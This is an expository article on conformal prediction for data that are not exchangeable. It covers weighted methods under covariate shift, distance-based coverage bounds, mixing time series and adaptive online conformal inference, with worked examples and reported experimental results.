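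The proof uses the bag of tiles. Under exchangeability, each of the $n+1$ points is equally likely to be the new one. Under a covariate shift, the point with input $x_i$ is the new one with probability proportional to $w(x_i)$, because making it the new point replaces its calibration probability with its test probability and changes nothing else. Given the bag, the new score is therefore drawn from the $n+1$ scores with these weighted probabilities, so it is at or below their weighted 90% quantile with probability at least 90%.

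Tibshirani and colleagues call observations *weighted exchangeable* if their joint density has the form

$$f(z_1,\dots,z_n)=w_1(z_1)\cdots w_n(z_n)\,g(z_1,\dots,z_n),$$

where $g$ does not depend on the order of its arguments. Ordinary exchangeability is the case in which every $w_i$ equals 1. The tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.1 at first and 0.2 ever after are weighted exchangeable, with $w_1=0.5$ for heads and 1.125 for tails. The definition also allows dependence, since $g$ can be the density of any exchangeable sequence. If every observation has its own weight function, finding the threshold generally means summing over all orderings, which is impractical. Under a covariate shift only the new point needs one, and the sum reduces to the formula above.

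The guarantee requires that every kind of input in the test data could also have occurred in the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) stresses that the test distribution must also be fixed in advance and not depend on the training data. This condition fails when a chemist uses the trained model to choose the next molecule to test. A 2022 extension by Clara Fannjiang and co-workers covers such cases, which they call *feedback covariate shift*. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) with a similar method that weights by label to handle changes in label frequencies.

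### Estimated weights

In practice we rarely know $w$. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell test inputs from calibration inputs, which requires no test labels. If the classifier gives probability $p$ that an input comes from the test data, its weight is $p/(1-p)$. This estimates $w$ up to a constant factor, which cancels in the threshold formula.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Each of 5,000 trials used a quarter of the data to fit a linear model and another quarter for calibration, then resampled the rest to create a known shift. With a 90% target, average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by logistic regression, which had the right form for this shift. Random forests reached the same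 average coverage as logistic regression but sometimes gave much longer intervals, and about 2% of their weights would have been infinite without a cap on the estimated probabilities.

If the weights are estimated from separate data, we can bound how much their errors reduce coverage. The estimated weights are exactly right for *some* test distribution, and coverage for that distribution is at least 90%. Coverage for the real test distribution is therefore at least 90% minus the total variation distance between the two. This distance can be large for complex inputs. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) calibrated an image classifier on clean photographs and tested it on corrupted ones. For the most severe corruptions, coverage was 29.8% without weights and only 48.2% with estimated weights.

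A problem remains even with perfect weights, because a few points may carry most of the weight. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is

$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

In the hospital example, 100 patients give an effective sample size $\hat n$ of about 31. In the wing experiment, the weighted method's coverage varied between trials about as much as the unweighted method's did with $\hat n$ calibration points and no shift.

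Now suppose children make up 1% of patients at the first hospital and half of those at the second, and only one of the 100 calibration patients is a child. That child has weight 50, and the effective sample size is about 4. A new child also has weight 50, which is a third of the new total of 150. Only a tenth of the total weight may lie above a finite threshold, so the method returns every possible answer for every child. Coverage for children is therefore 100%, and the usual upper bound of $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$ no longer applies.

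One can sometimes avoid estimating a complicated $w$. If the distribution of medical records differs between two hospitals only because they treat different shares of children, the second hospital needs to report only its share. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest this approach for hospitals that cannot exchange private records.

### An unknown change

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop the requirement to know the change. We choose a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration point before seeing the data, with higher weights for points that we expect to resemble the new one. The new point has weight 1, and we compute the threshold as before. With $S=(S_1,\dots,S_{n+1})$ as the list of scores and $S^i$ as the same list after swapping the $i$-th score with the last, they prove that

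$$P(Y_{n+1}\in C)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_{TV}(S,S^i),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+w_1+\dots+w_n}.$$

Here $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. The theorem makes no assumption about the data. If they are exchangeable, swapping does not change the list's distribution, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds for any fixed weights. By contrast, errors in estimating $w(x)$ can lower coverage even if no shift has occurred.

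For split conformal prediction, the proof goes as follows:

1. Give position $i$ the weight $\tilde w_i$, and the last position the remaining weight. Call a position *strange* if its score is above the weighted $1-\alpha$ quantile of the whole list. The strange positions always have a total weight of at most $\alpha$.
2. Pick a position $K$ at random, with probabilities equal to these weights, and swap its score with the last one.
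3. If the prediction set misses the true answer, $K$ is strange in the swapped list. The new score was above a threshold computed with the last position's weight at infinity. After the swap, that weight belongs to an ordinary calibration score instead, so the quantile is no higher than the threshold, and the new score, now in position $K$, is still above it.
4. For each $i$, the probability that position $i$ is strange in $S^i$ is at most its probability of being strange in $S$ plus $d_{TV}(S,S^i)$. Averaging over $K$ turns the first part into the expected weight of the strange positions, which is at most $\alpha$. The second part becomes the sum in the theorem.

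The proof swaps only two scores at a time, so the data as a whole need not be close to exchangeable. Suppose a coin's probability of heads alternates between 0.49 and 0.51. A long enough sequence of these tosses can be distinguished from any exchangeable sequence with near certainty. But swapping two tosses makes so little difference that conformal prediction loses at most 4 percentage points of coverage.

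### A slow drift

For independent data, swapping two points changes the distribution at two positions. If the distributions of point $i$ and the new point are at distance $d_i$, the distance after the swap is therefore at most $2d_i$. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation at each step, so that a point $k$ steps back is at distance at most $0.0001k$. With 1,000 equally weighted points, the loss of coverage is at most

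$$\frac{1}{1001}\sum_{k=1}^{1000}2\times0.0001\,k=0.1,$$

or 10 percentage points. If the weights instead shrink by a factor $\rho$ with each step back, the loss is at most $2\times0.0001/(1-\rho)$, which is 2 points for $\rho=0.99$. Aiming for 92% then guarantees 90%.

| Weights | Largest loss of coverage | Sum of weights, with the new point | Finite intervals possible up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 points | 1,001 | 99.9% |
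| 0.999 per step | 8.4 points | 633 | 99.8% |
| 0.99 per step | 2.0 points | 100 | Just under 99% |
| 0.95 per step | 0.4 points | 20 | Just under 95% |

Faster decay protects better against drift but uses less of the data. With $\rho=0.99$, the new point has about 1% of the total weight, so the method can't give a finite 99% interval however many old observations there are. If all calibration weights are zero, the bound on lost coverage is zero, but the prediction set always includes every possible answer. Barber and colleagues leave open how best to choose the weights.

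If the distribution changed suddenly $k$ steps ago, weights that decay by a factor of $\rho$ per step limit the loss of coverage to at most $\rho^k$. With $\rho=0.99$, this bound is 37 percentage points after 100 observations and 5 points after 300. With equal weights on 1,000 observations, the bound is still 70 points after 300 observations.

Coverage can also exceed the target, but if no scores are tied, it does so by at most the new point's share of the weight plus the same sum of distances. For exchangeable data and $\rho=0.99$, coverage at a 90% target is therefore between 90% and about 91%.

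### Electricity transfers between two states

Barber and colleagues tested the method on half-hourly electricity records from New South Wales and Victoria, Australia, from 1996 to 1999. They used the price and demand in each state to predict how much electricity flowed between the two. To remove daily cycles, they kept only the hours from 9 a.m. to noon, which left 3,444 observations. They used full conformal prediction with a linear model and a 90% coverage target, then repeated the experiment on a shuffled copy of the data.

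| Method | Coverage, original order | Width | Coverage, shuffled | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% | 0.639 |
| Scores weighted by 0.99 per step | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% | 0.652 |
| Scores and training weighted | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% | 0.663 |

The unweighted method lost most of its coverage in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier. Weighting the scores brought coverage nearly back to the target, with intervals about 7% wider. On the shuffled data, the weighted methods had 90.8% coverage, within the 90% to 91% range that the theory gives for exchangeable data.

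The last method in the table also gives recent observations more weight when fitting the model, which made its intervals the narrowest on the original data. Full conformal prediction normally rules this out because the fitted model must not depend on the order of the data. Barber and colleagues restore the guarantee by picking a random position, as in step 2 of the proof, and swapping the point there with the new one before training.

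Weights help less if no calibration data closely resemble the test data. In another experiment, Barber and colleagues used counties in the US Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote changed elsewhere between 2016 and 2020. Coverage was 74.3% without weights. Giving more weight to counties with similar demographics in 2016 raised it to 82.0%, and using weights in training as well raised it to 84.0%, still below the 90% target.

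### Why total variation can be too strict

Total variation counts every difference between two distributions, including differences that don't affect coverage. Comparing the distributions of scores instead of raw data removes some of these. For example, if house sizes change but the distribution of the model's errors doesn't, the theorem guarantees no loss of coverage.

Even the scores can differ in irrelevant ways. Suppose a house-price model's calibration errors are spread evenly between $0 and $50,000, and its test errors are spread the same way but then rounded to the nearest $100. A calibration error has probability 0 of being a multiple of $100, while a test error has probability 1, so the total variation distance is 1. The theorem then allows a loss of up to 100 percentage points, although rounding hardly changes how many errors lie below a threshold.

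The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* between two score distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event of the form "the score is at most $q$". In the rounding example it is 0.1 points. If the calibration scores are IID and the new score is independent of them, coverage falls by at most this distance. This is because the calibration set fixes the threshold, and coverage is then the probability that the new score is at or below it. Changing the new score's distribution can change that probability by at most the distance. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026) prove this in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* and extend it to calibration scores with different distributions.

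In Paul and Kuchibhotla's example, the $n$ calibration scores are the fixed numbers $\frac{1}{2n},\frac{3}{2n},\dots,\frac{2n-1}{2n}$, and the new score is uniform between 0 and 1. The total variation distance between each calibration score and the new score is 1, so the bound of Barber and colleagues gives no useful guarantee. But with 99 calibration scores and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th score, $89.5/99$, so coverage is 90.4%. Paul and Kuchibhotla guarantee at least 88.5% coverage for a modified method that uses the 94th score as the threshold.

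Their bound is sometimes the larger one. When the calibration scores have different distributions, it includes the sum of the squared distances between each score's distribution and the new score's distribution. In the drift example with 1,000 equal weights, this sum can reach 3.3, and their bound for the usual method then allows a loss of 27 points instead of 10.

Paul and Kuchibhotla also improve the bound for dependent scores with equal weights. Barber and colleagues measure the distance for each swap and then average the distances. Paul and Kuchibhotla instead average the distributions of all the swapped lists, including the unswapped one, and then measure a single distance. This distance is never larger than the average of the separate distances, and it can be smaller because differences in opposite directions can cancel.

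### Bounds from optimal transport

Optimal transport measures how far scores must move to turn one distribution into another. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest possible average movement. Rounding to the nearest $100 moves an error by $25 on average, so the distance between the original and rounded distributions is $25.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that for large calibration sets, coverage changes by at most $\sqrt{2LW}$ in either direction, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $L$ is the highest density of the calibration scores. Correia and Louizos bound the *average* size of this change over all coverage levels from 0 to 100% by $LW$.

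To compare these bounds, take the same calibration errors, for which $L=1/50{,}000$, and a second change in which half the errors between $40,000 and $45,000 grow by $5,000. The errors that grow are 5% of all errors, so $W$ is $250. With a 90% target and a large calibration set, the threshold is close to $45,000, and coverage falls to 85%.

| | Rounded errors | Larger errors near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
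| Actual gap at the 90% level | At most 0.1 points | 5 points |
| Total variation bound, after swapping | 100 points | 9.8 points |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound | 0.1 points | 5 points |
| Xu and colleagues' bound | 3.2 points | 10 points |
| Correia and Louizos's bound, average over levels | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |

The bound of Xu and colleagues is never tighter than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound, because they derive it from that distance. The average bound can be far below the loss at the level someone uses, as the last column shows. The main advantage of the Wasserstein distance is that one can estimate it from samples and reduce it by adjusting a model or its calibration weights. Xu and colleagues do this during training, for test data that are an unknown mixture of the training sources. Across six data sets, they cut the average coverage gap to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller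 than those of a worst-case method.

Computing the test scores normally requires labelled test data. Correia and Louizos avoid this for classifiers by using the lowest and highest scores of all possible labels, because the true label's score must lie between them. This gives a looser bound on the average gap, and they choose calibration weights that minimise this bound. A variant replaces the two extremes with the scores of labels drawn from the model's own probabilities and of labels drawn uniformly at random. The distribution of true scores usually lies between the distributions of these two sets of scores, but this is not guaranteed.

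With 300 labelled clean images and 300 unlabelled corrupted ones, the first version raised coverage on the most severely corrupted photographs from 29.8% to 74.7%, and the variant raised it to 84.0%. A simpler correction based on the model's uncertainty reached 86.1%. When the label frequencies changed too, however, the simpler correction covered only 31.2%, while the variant covered 84.5%. None of these methods guarantees the 90% target. Calibrating with labelled corrupted images reached it, but the prediction sets contained an average of 339 of the 1,000 possible labels.

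## What can be guaranteed for data that depend on their past?

If the dependence between observations fades fast enough over time, guarantees for IID data still hold approximately, but they are often only as strong as they would be with far fewer independent observations. Without any assumption about the data, a method can still guarantee what share of its prediction sets will fail to contain the true value in the long run, though the sets can be useless at any given time.

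### Dependence that fades

Suppose tomorrow's weather, wet or dry, is the same as today's with probability 0.9. After a wet day, the chance of rain is 90% one day later, 55% ten days later and almost exactly 50% thirty days later. The weather is *stationary*, meaning that a run of days of any given length has the same joint distribution whenever it starts. It is not exchangeable, because neighbouring days are more likely to have the same weather than distant ones.

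A process is *mixing* if its distant future is nearly independent of its past. The most common measure in learning theory is the *β-mixing coefficient* $\beta(\tau)$. Take all observations up to some day, skip the next $\tau$ and take all the later ones. Then $\beta(\tau)$ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of these two stretches and the distribution they would have if they were independent. For the weather, it is

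$$\beta(\tau)=\tfrac12\cdot0.8^{\tau+1},$$

which is 0.4 if we skip no days and 0.005 if we skip 20.

Flips of the unidentified coin are not mixing, because dependence between exchangeable observations doesn't fade as the time between them grows. An infinite sequence that is both exchangeable and mixing is therefore IID.

### Blocking

Suppose we have 10,000 observations that are nearly independent only if they are at least 100 steps apart. If we keep every 100th observation, we have 100 that are nearly IID. Hoeffding's inequality then gives their average a 95% margin of 13.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 10,000 IID observations. The margin is ten times wider because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

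Bin Yu introduced this *blocking* argument to learning theory in 1994, and *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) gives a simple version. We can pair $B$ spaced observations with $B$ IID ones so that the two samples differ with probability at most $(B-1)\beta$, where $\beta$ is the mixing coefficient for the gap between consecutive spaced observations. Any IID bound then applies to the spaced observations if we add $(B-1)\beta$ to its failure probability. With 100 observations and $\beta=0.0001$, that adds about 1 percentage point.

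We can also use the other 9,900 observations. They form 99 more series of the same kind, and the overall average is the average of the 100 series averages. The exponential in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality is convex, so the bound for one series also applies to the overall average. But the bound doesn't get tighter, so its *effective sample size* is still 100.

The true loss of precision can be much smaller. In the weather example, a spacing of 50 days makes the dependence negligible, which gives 10,000 days an effective sample size of 200. But the correlation between days $k$ apart is $0.8^k$, and with these correlations the variance of the share of wet days is only about nine times what it would be if the days were independent. The share is therefore as precise as one computed from about 1,100 independent days.

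### A generalisation bound for mixing data

*Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) uses blocking to bound how far a model's test error can exceed its training error. Test error here is the expected loss on an independent draw from the stationary distribution, not on the next observation. The paper assumes only that, given everything up to $d$ steps ago, the expected loss of any fixed model is at most $\phi_d$ below its test error. This is weaker than β-mixing, because even a strong dependence has little effect on $\phi_d$ if it barely affects the loss.

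For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test error}-\text{training error}\ \le\ \frac{dD}{\eta n}+\frac\eta2+\phi_d+\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

As in other PAC-Bayesian bounds, $D$ measures how far the learner's choice is from a prior fixed in advance. It is $\ln M$ if the learner picks one of $M$ models with equal prior weight. The number $\eta>0$ must also be fixed in advance, and at its best value the first two terms sum to $\sqrt{2dD/n}$.

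Suppose $\delta=5\%$ and a learner picks one of 1,000 models using 10,000 observations. For IID data we can set $d=1$ and $\phi_1=0$, which gives a bound of 6.2 percentage points. With $d=100$ the bound is 61.6 points plus $\phi_{100}$, and reducing the 61.6 points to about 6 would take a million observations.

The proof uses a hypothetical online learner that chooses a model at each step using only data at least $d$ steps old. With this delay, the learner can predict almost nothing about how each new loss will deviate from its expected value, and blocking bounds the sum of these deviations. The delay also makes the learner perform worse. One way to handle the delay is to run $d$ copies of the learner in rotation, but each copy then sees only $n/d$ observations.

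A larger $d$ lowers $\phi_d$ but leaves fewer effective observations. If $\phi_d$ falls exponentially, like $e^{-d/\tau}$, then $d=\tau\ln n$ is enough, and the bound still shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. If $\phi_d$ falls only like $1/d$, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

One current use of these results is in reinforcement learning, where each state an agent visits depends on the previous one. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) applies effective sample sizes to deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network on the agent's experience.

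### Why mixing rates are hard to verify

We can use these bounds only if we know how fast the dependence fades. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms*, complained that papers on time series assume mixing but never test it. For many standard models, theory gives the form of the decay, such as exponential, but not the mixing coefficients themselves. These are hard to estimate because they compare the entire past with the entire future. McDonald and colleagues approximate them using only a few observations on either side of the gap between past and future. Their estimates converge to the true values as the dataset and the number of observations used on each side both grow.

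*Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) proves that consistent estimation of mixing properties is possible for any stationary ergodic process, meaning one whose long-run averages converge to the expected values. *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (2026) studies the same problem for a stricter kind of mixing. But consistency only guarantees that an estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows, and it doesn't provide an error margin for a given finite sample.

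No finite sample can rule out dependence that lasts longer than the sample. Suppose someone tosses one of two coins, with heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and secretly swaps it for the other with probability one in a million before each toss. With 99% probability, 10,000 tosses contain no swap and look IID, with about 20% or 80% heads. Yet the process mixes, and in the long run half the tosses are heads. For estimating that long-run share, the 10,000 tosses are about as informative as one observation.

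### Why split conformal prediction often works on time series

Split conformal prediction often has close to its target coverage on time series, although such data are far from exchangeable. The coverage-gap bound of Barber and colleagues doesn't explain this, because it grows with how much the scores' joint distribution changes when the newest score is swapped with an older one. If the scores are daily temperatures, the swap can put a July value among December ones, which changes the joint distribution greatly.

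Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, move whole stretches of the series instead and leave a gap between them. Suppose the model was trained on separate data, the series is stationary and the model doesn't use previous observations as inputs. With $n$ calibration points, they prove that

$$P(Y_{n+1}\in C)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\min_{\tau}\Big\{\frac{\tau}{n+1}+2\beta(\tau)\Big\}.$$

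The proof is a version of the rank argument. Let $m=n+1$ be the number of scores, including the new one.

1. If the prediction set misses, at most $\alpha m$ of the scores are as high as the new one, counting the new one itself. This remains true if we delete $\tau$ of the older scores.
2. Delete them so that the last $k$ scores form a separate stretch. The shortened list is then an early stretch, a gap and a late stretch that ends with the new score.
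3. Compare it with another list, in which the first $k$ scores of the series come last and the scores after a gap of $\tau$ come first. Both lists consist of two nearly independent stretches of the same lengths, so the total variation distance between them is at most $2\beta(\tau)$. The second list ends with score number $k$.
4. If at most $\alpha m$ scores in the second list are as high as score $k$, then at most $\alpha m+\tau$ scores in the whole series are. At most $\alpha m+\tau$ positions can satisfy this. Averaging over all $k$ from 1 to $m$ therefore bounds the probability of a miss by $\alpha+\tau/m+2\beta(\tau)$.

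(If $k$ is too large to leave room for a gap, both lists are single stretches of equal length, and stationarity makes their distributions identical.)

Suppose a model's errors depend only on the day's weather and independent noise. With 999 calibration days, the best choice is $\tau=23$, and coverage falls by at most 2.8 percentage points. With 9,999 days, the drop is at most 0.4 points.

With 10,000 observations, where those 100 steps apart are nearly independent, the loss in coverage is about 1 percentage point, whereas blocking gives a bound of the order of 10 percentage points. The blocking argument works by showing that the threshold is close to its ideal value, but marginal coverage only requires thresholds that are too low to be balanced on average by ones that are too high. Coverage for a particular calibration set can still vary as much as it would with 100 IID observations.

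Barber and Pananjady also simulated errors that are sums of the latest $t+1$ independent shocks, so that errors more than $t$ steps apart are independent. The loss of coverage appeared to be proportional to $t/n$. Their theorem explains this, since $\beta(t)=0$ and so the loss is at most $t/(n+1)$. The bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. For a 90% target and continuous data, the loss for some stationary series is at least 22.5% of the bound.

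People usually train the model on the earlier part of the same series. The first calibration points then resemble the last training points, so the model may fit them unusually well. Barber and Pananjady handle this by ignoring the first few calibration scores in the proof, though the method still uses them. In the weather example with 999 calibration days, the bound rises from 2.8 to 3.2 points. Forecasting models also tend to use the latest $L$ observations as inputs, which makes successive scores dependent even when the data are IID. In that case, the dependence lowers coverage by at most $L/(n-L+1)$.

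Methods that hold out one point at a time are less robust. If the jackknife leaves out a single day, the model still trains on the days before and after it, so its error on that day is too small. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) therefore leaves out a window of neighbouring observations.

These results don't cover trends. If a model's errors grow every month, the series isn't stationary, and more calibration data may not help.

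### Adaptive conformal inference

On election night in 2020, *The Washington Post* used conformal prediction to forecast vote totals in US counties that had not finished counting. Eastern counties tend to report before western ones, and rural counties before urban ones, so the counties still to report were not exchangeable with the earlier ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method for such cases that makes no assumption about the data. Instead of always using the error level $\alpha$, it uses a level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every prediction:

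$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and $\gamma>0$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. If $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the method returns every possible answer. If it is above 1, the method returns the empty set.

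The long-run guarantee takes two steps to derive. First, $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Each update moves it by less than $\gamma$, and once it falls below 0, the next set contains everything, so the prediction is a hit and the level rises. Above 1, the next set is empty, so the prediction is a miss and the level falls. Second, adding up the updates from 1 to $T$ gives

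$$\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1=\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

The left side is bounded, so dividing by $\gamma T$ gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\ \le\ \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This guarantee holds for every sequence, even one that an adversary chooses, and involves no probability. With $\alpha_1=0.1$ and a step size of $\gamma=0.005$, the share of misses is within 18.1 percentage points of 10% after 1,000 predictions and within 1.8 points after 10,000. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.05 tightens these margins to 1.9 and 0.19 points, but makes the size of the prediction sets fluctuate more. The method needs the true answer after each prediction.

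Gibbs and Candès replayed the election with about 3,000 counties ordered by time zone. With a fixed level, coverage over 300 neighbouring counties fell well below 90% whenever the time zone changed. The adaptive method's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as that of independent predictions would have. The method did equally well at predicting the volatility of 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, where the fixed level failed. But when they measured errors in absolute terms rather than relative to the predicted volatility, coverage over two-year windows swung widely, although the long-run guarantee was the same.

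### Right on average, useless every day

A forecaster can achieve exactly 90% long-run coverage without any data by predicting a range that includes every possible temperature on nine days out of ten and an empty range on the tenth. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a similar method whose share of misses over $T$ predictions is within $1/T$ of the target, a tighter bound than that of adaptive conformal inference.

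*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) distinguishes the gap between average coverage and the target from the average size of the daily gaps. The forecaster's average coverage is 90%, which matches the target, so the first gap is zero. But coverage is 10 points too high on nine days and 90 points too low on the tenth, so the average daily gap is 18 points. Controlling this average requires assumptions. Liang and colleagues assume that the observations are independent and that their distribution changes abruptly at most $N$ times, at unknown moments. Their method recalibrates when it detects a change. Its average gap is at most of the order of $\sqrt{(N+1)/T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no method based on past scores can do better in general.

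Adaptive conformal inference can also return useless sets, even for IID data. In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) study a version that raises the score threshold after a miss and lowers it after a hit. They prove that with a fixed step size, coverage is 0% infinitely often and 100% infinitely often. Coverage reaches 0% because a run of hits long enough to push the threshold below every possible score eventually occurs, though with a small step size this may take a very long time.

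If the steps shrink slightly faster than $1/\sqrt t$, the threshold converges to the correct value for IID data, and the share of misses still approaches the target for every sequence of bounded scores. But with small steps, the threshold adjusts slowly to a change late in the sequence. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) avoids choosing a step size by using an algorithm that divides money between two imaginary stocks, one that pays off after misses and one that pays off after hits.

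If intervals must also be short, no algorithm can be optimal for both arbitrary and exchangeable data. Srinivas considers algorithms whose average interval length, on every sequence, stays within a fixed factor of the best fixed interval chosen in hindsight. On some IID sequences, any such algorithm must exceed the target miss rate $\alpha$ by a factor that can grow like $\ln(1/\alpha)$.

### What long-run coverage costs when the data are IID

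In November 2026, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, determined how much a long-run guarantee costs if the data turn out to be IID. They require that on every sequence, and at every time $T$,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\ \le\ \kappa\,T^{-b},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant and a larger $b$ between 0 and 1 means a stricter guarantee. They compare each method with an oracle that knows the distribution and has coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$ at every step. The cost is the expected number of steps at which one of the two sets contains the true answer and the other doesn't.

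The lowest worst-case cost that any method can achieve grows like $T^{\max\{1/2,\,b\}}$, with a phase transition at $b=\tfrac12$. When $b\le\tfrac12$, the guarantee doesn't raise the growth rate, because learning the distribution from data already adds a cost of about $\sqrt T$, the same rate as for ordinary split conformal prediction. When $b>\tfrac12$, the guarantee itself is the main source of the cost.

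The transition comes from random variation in the oracle's number of misses. In 10,000 steps at a 90% target, the oracle misses 1,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The table shows how far the number of misses may be from 1,000 if $\kappa=0.5$, and how fast the penalties grow.

| Strictness $b$ | Allowed distance from 1,000 misses | Lowest possible cost | Cost of adaptive conformal inference |
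|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 315 | $T^{0.5}$ | $T^{0.65}$ |
| 0.5 | 50 | $T^{0.5}$ | $T^{0.75}$ |
| 0.7 | 7.9 | $T^{0.7}$ | $T^{0.85}$ |
| 1 | 0.5 | $T$ | $T$ |

The oracle would almost never break the limit at $b=0.3$ but would routinely break it at $b=0.7$. A method that stays within the limit at $b=0.7$ must therefore often output sets that differ from the correct ones.

The last column assumes that the threshold moves in steps proportional to $t^{b-1}$, which satisfies the requirement with a larger $\kappa$. Adaptive conformal inference has a larger penalty than necessary for every $b$ strictly between 0 and 1, because each new observation moves the threshold even when the threshold is already right. With a fixed step size, $b=1$ and the penalty is proportional to $T$. The $1/T$ bound that Gibbs and Candès proved is therefore the kind of guarantee with the largest penalty, since the sets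 never settle on the correct ones, however many IID observations arrive.

Gui and colleagues achieve the lowest growth rate with a simple change to split conformal prediction. Their method returns every possible answer if a miss at the next step would break the limit, the empty set if a hit would break it, and the unchanged conformal set otherwise. In simulations with 250,000 IID steps, these interventions added almost no loss at $b=0.3$, and the method's total loss grew more slowly than that of adaptive conformal inference at all three levels compared (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7).

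If the data are not IID, the same rule can maintain its guarantee only by returning trivial sets, which contain every possible answer. Suppose the distribution shifts and the conformal sets keep missing 30% of the time instead of 10%. To hold the long-run miss rate at 10%, the method must eventually return trivial sets on two days out of three.
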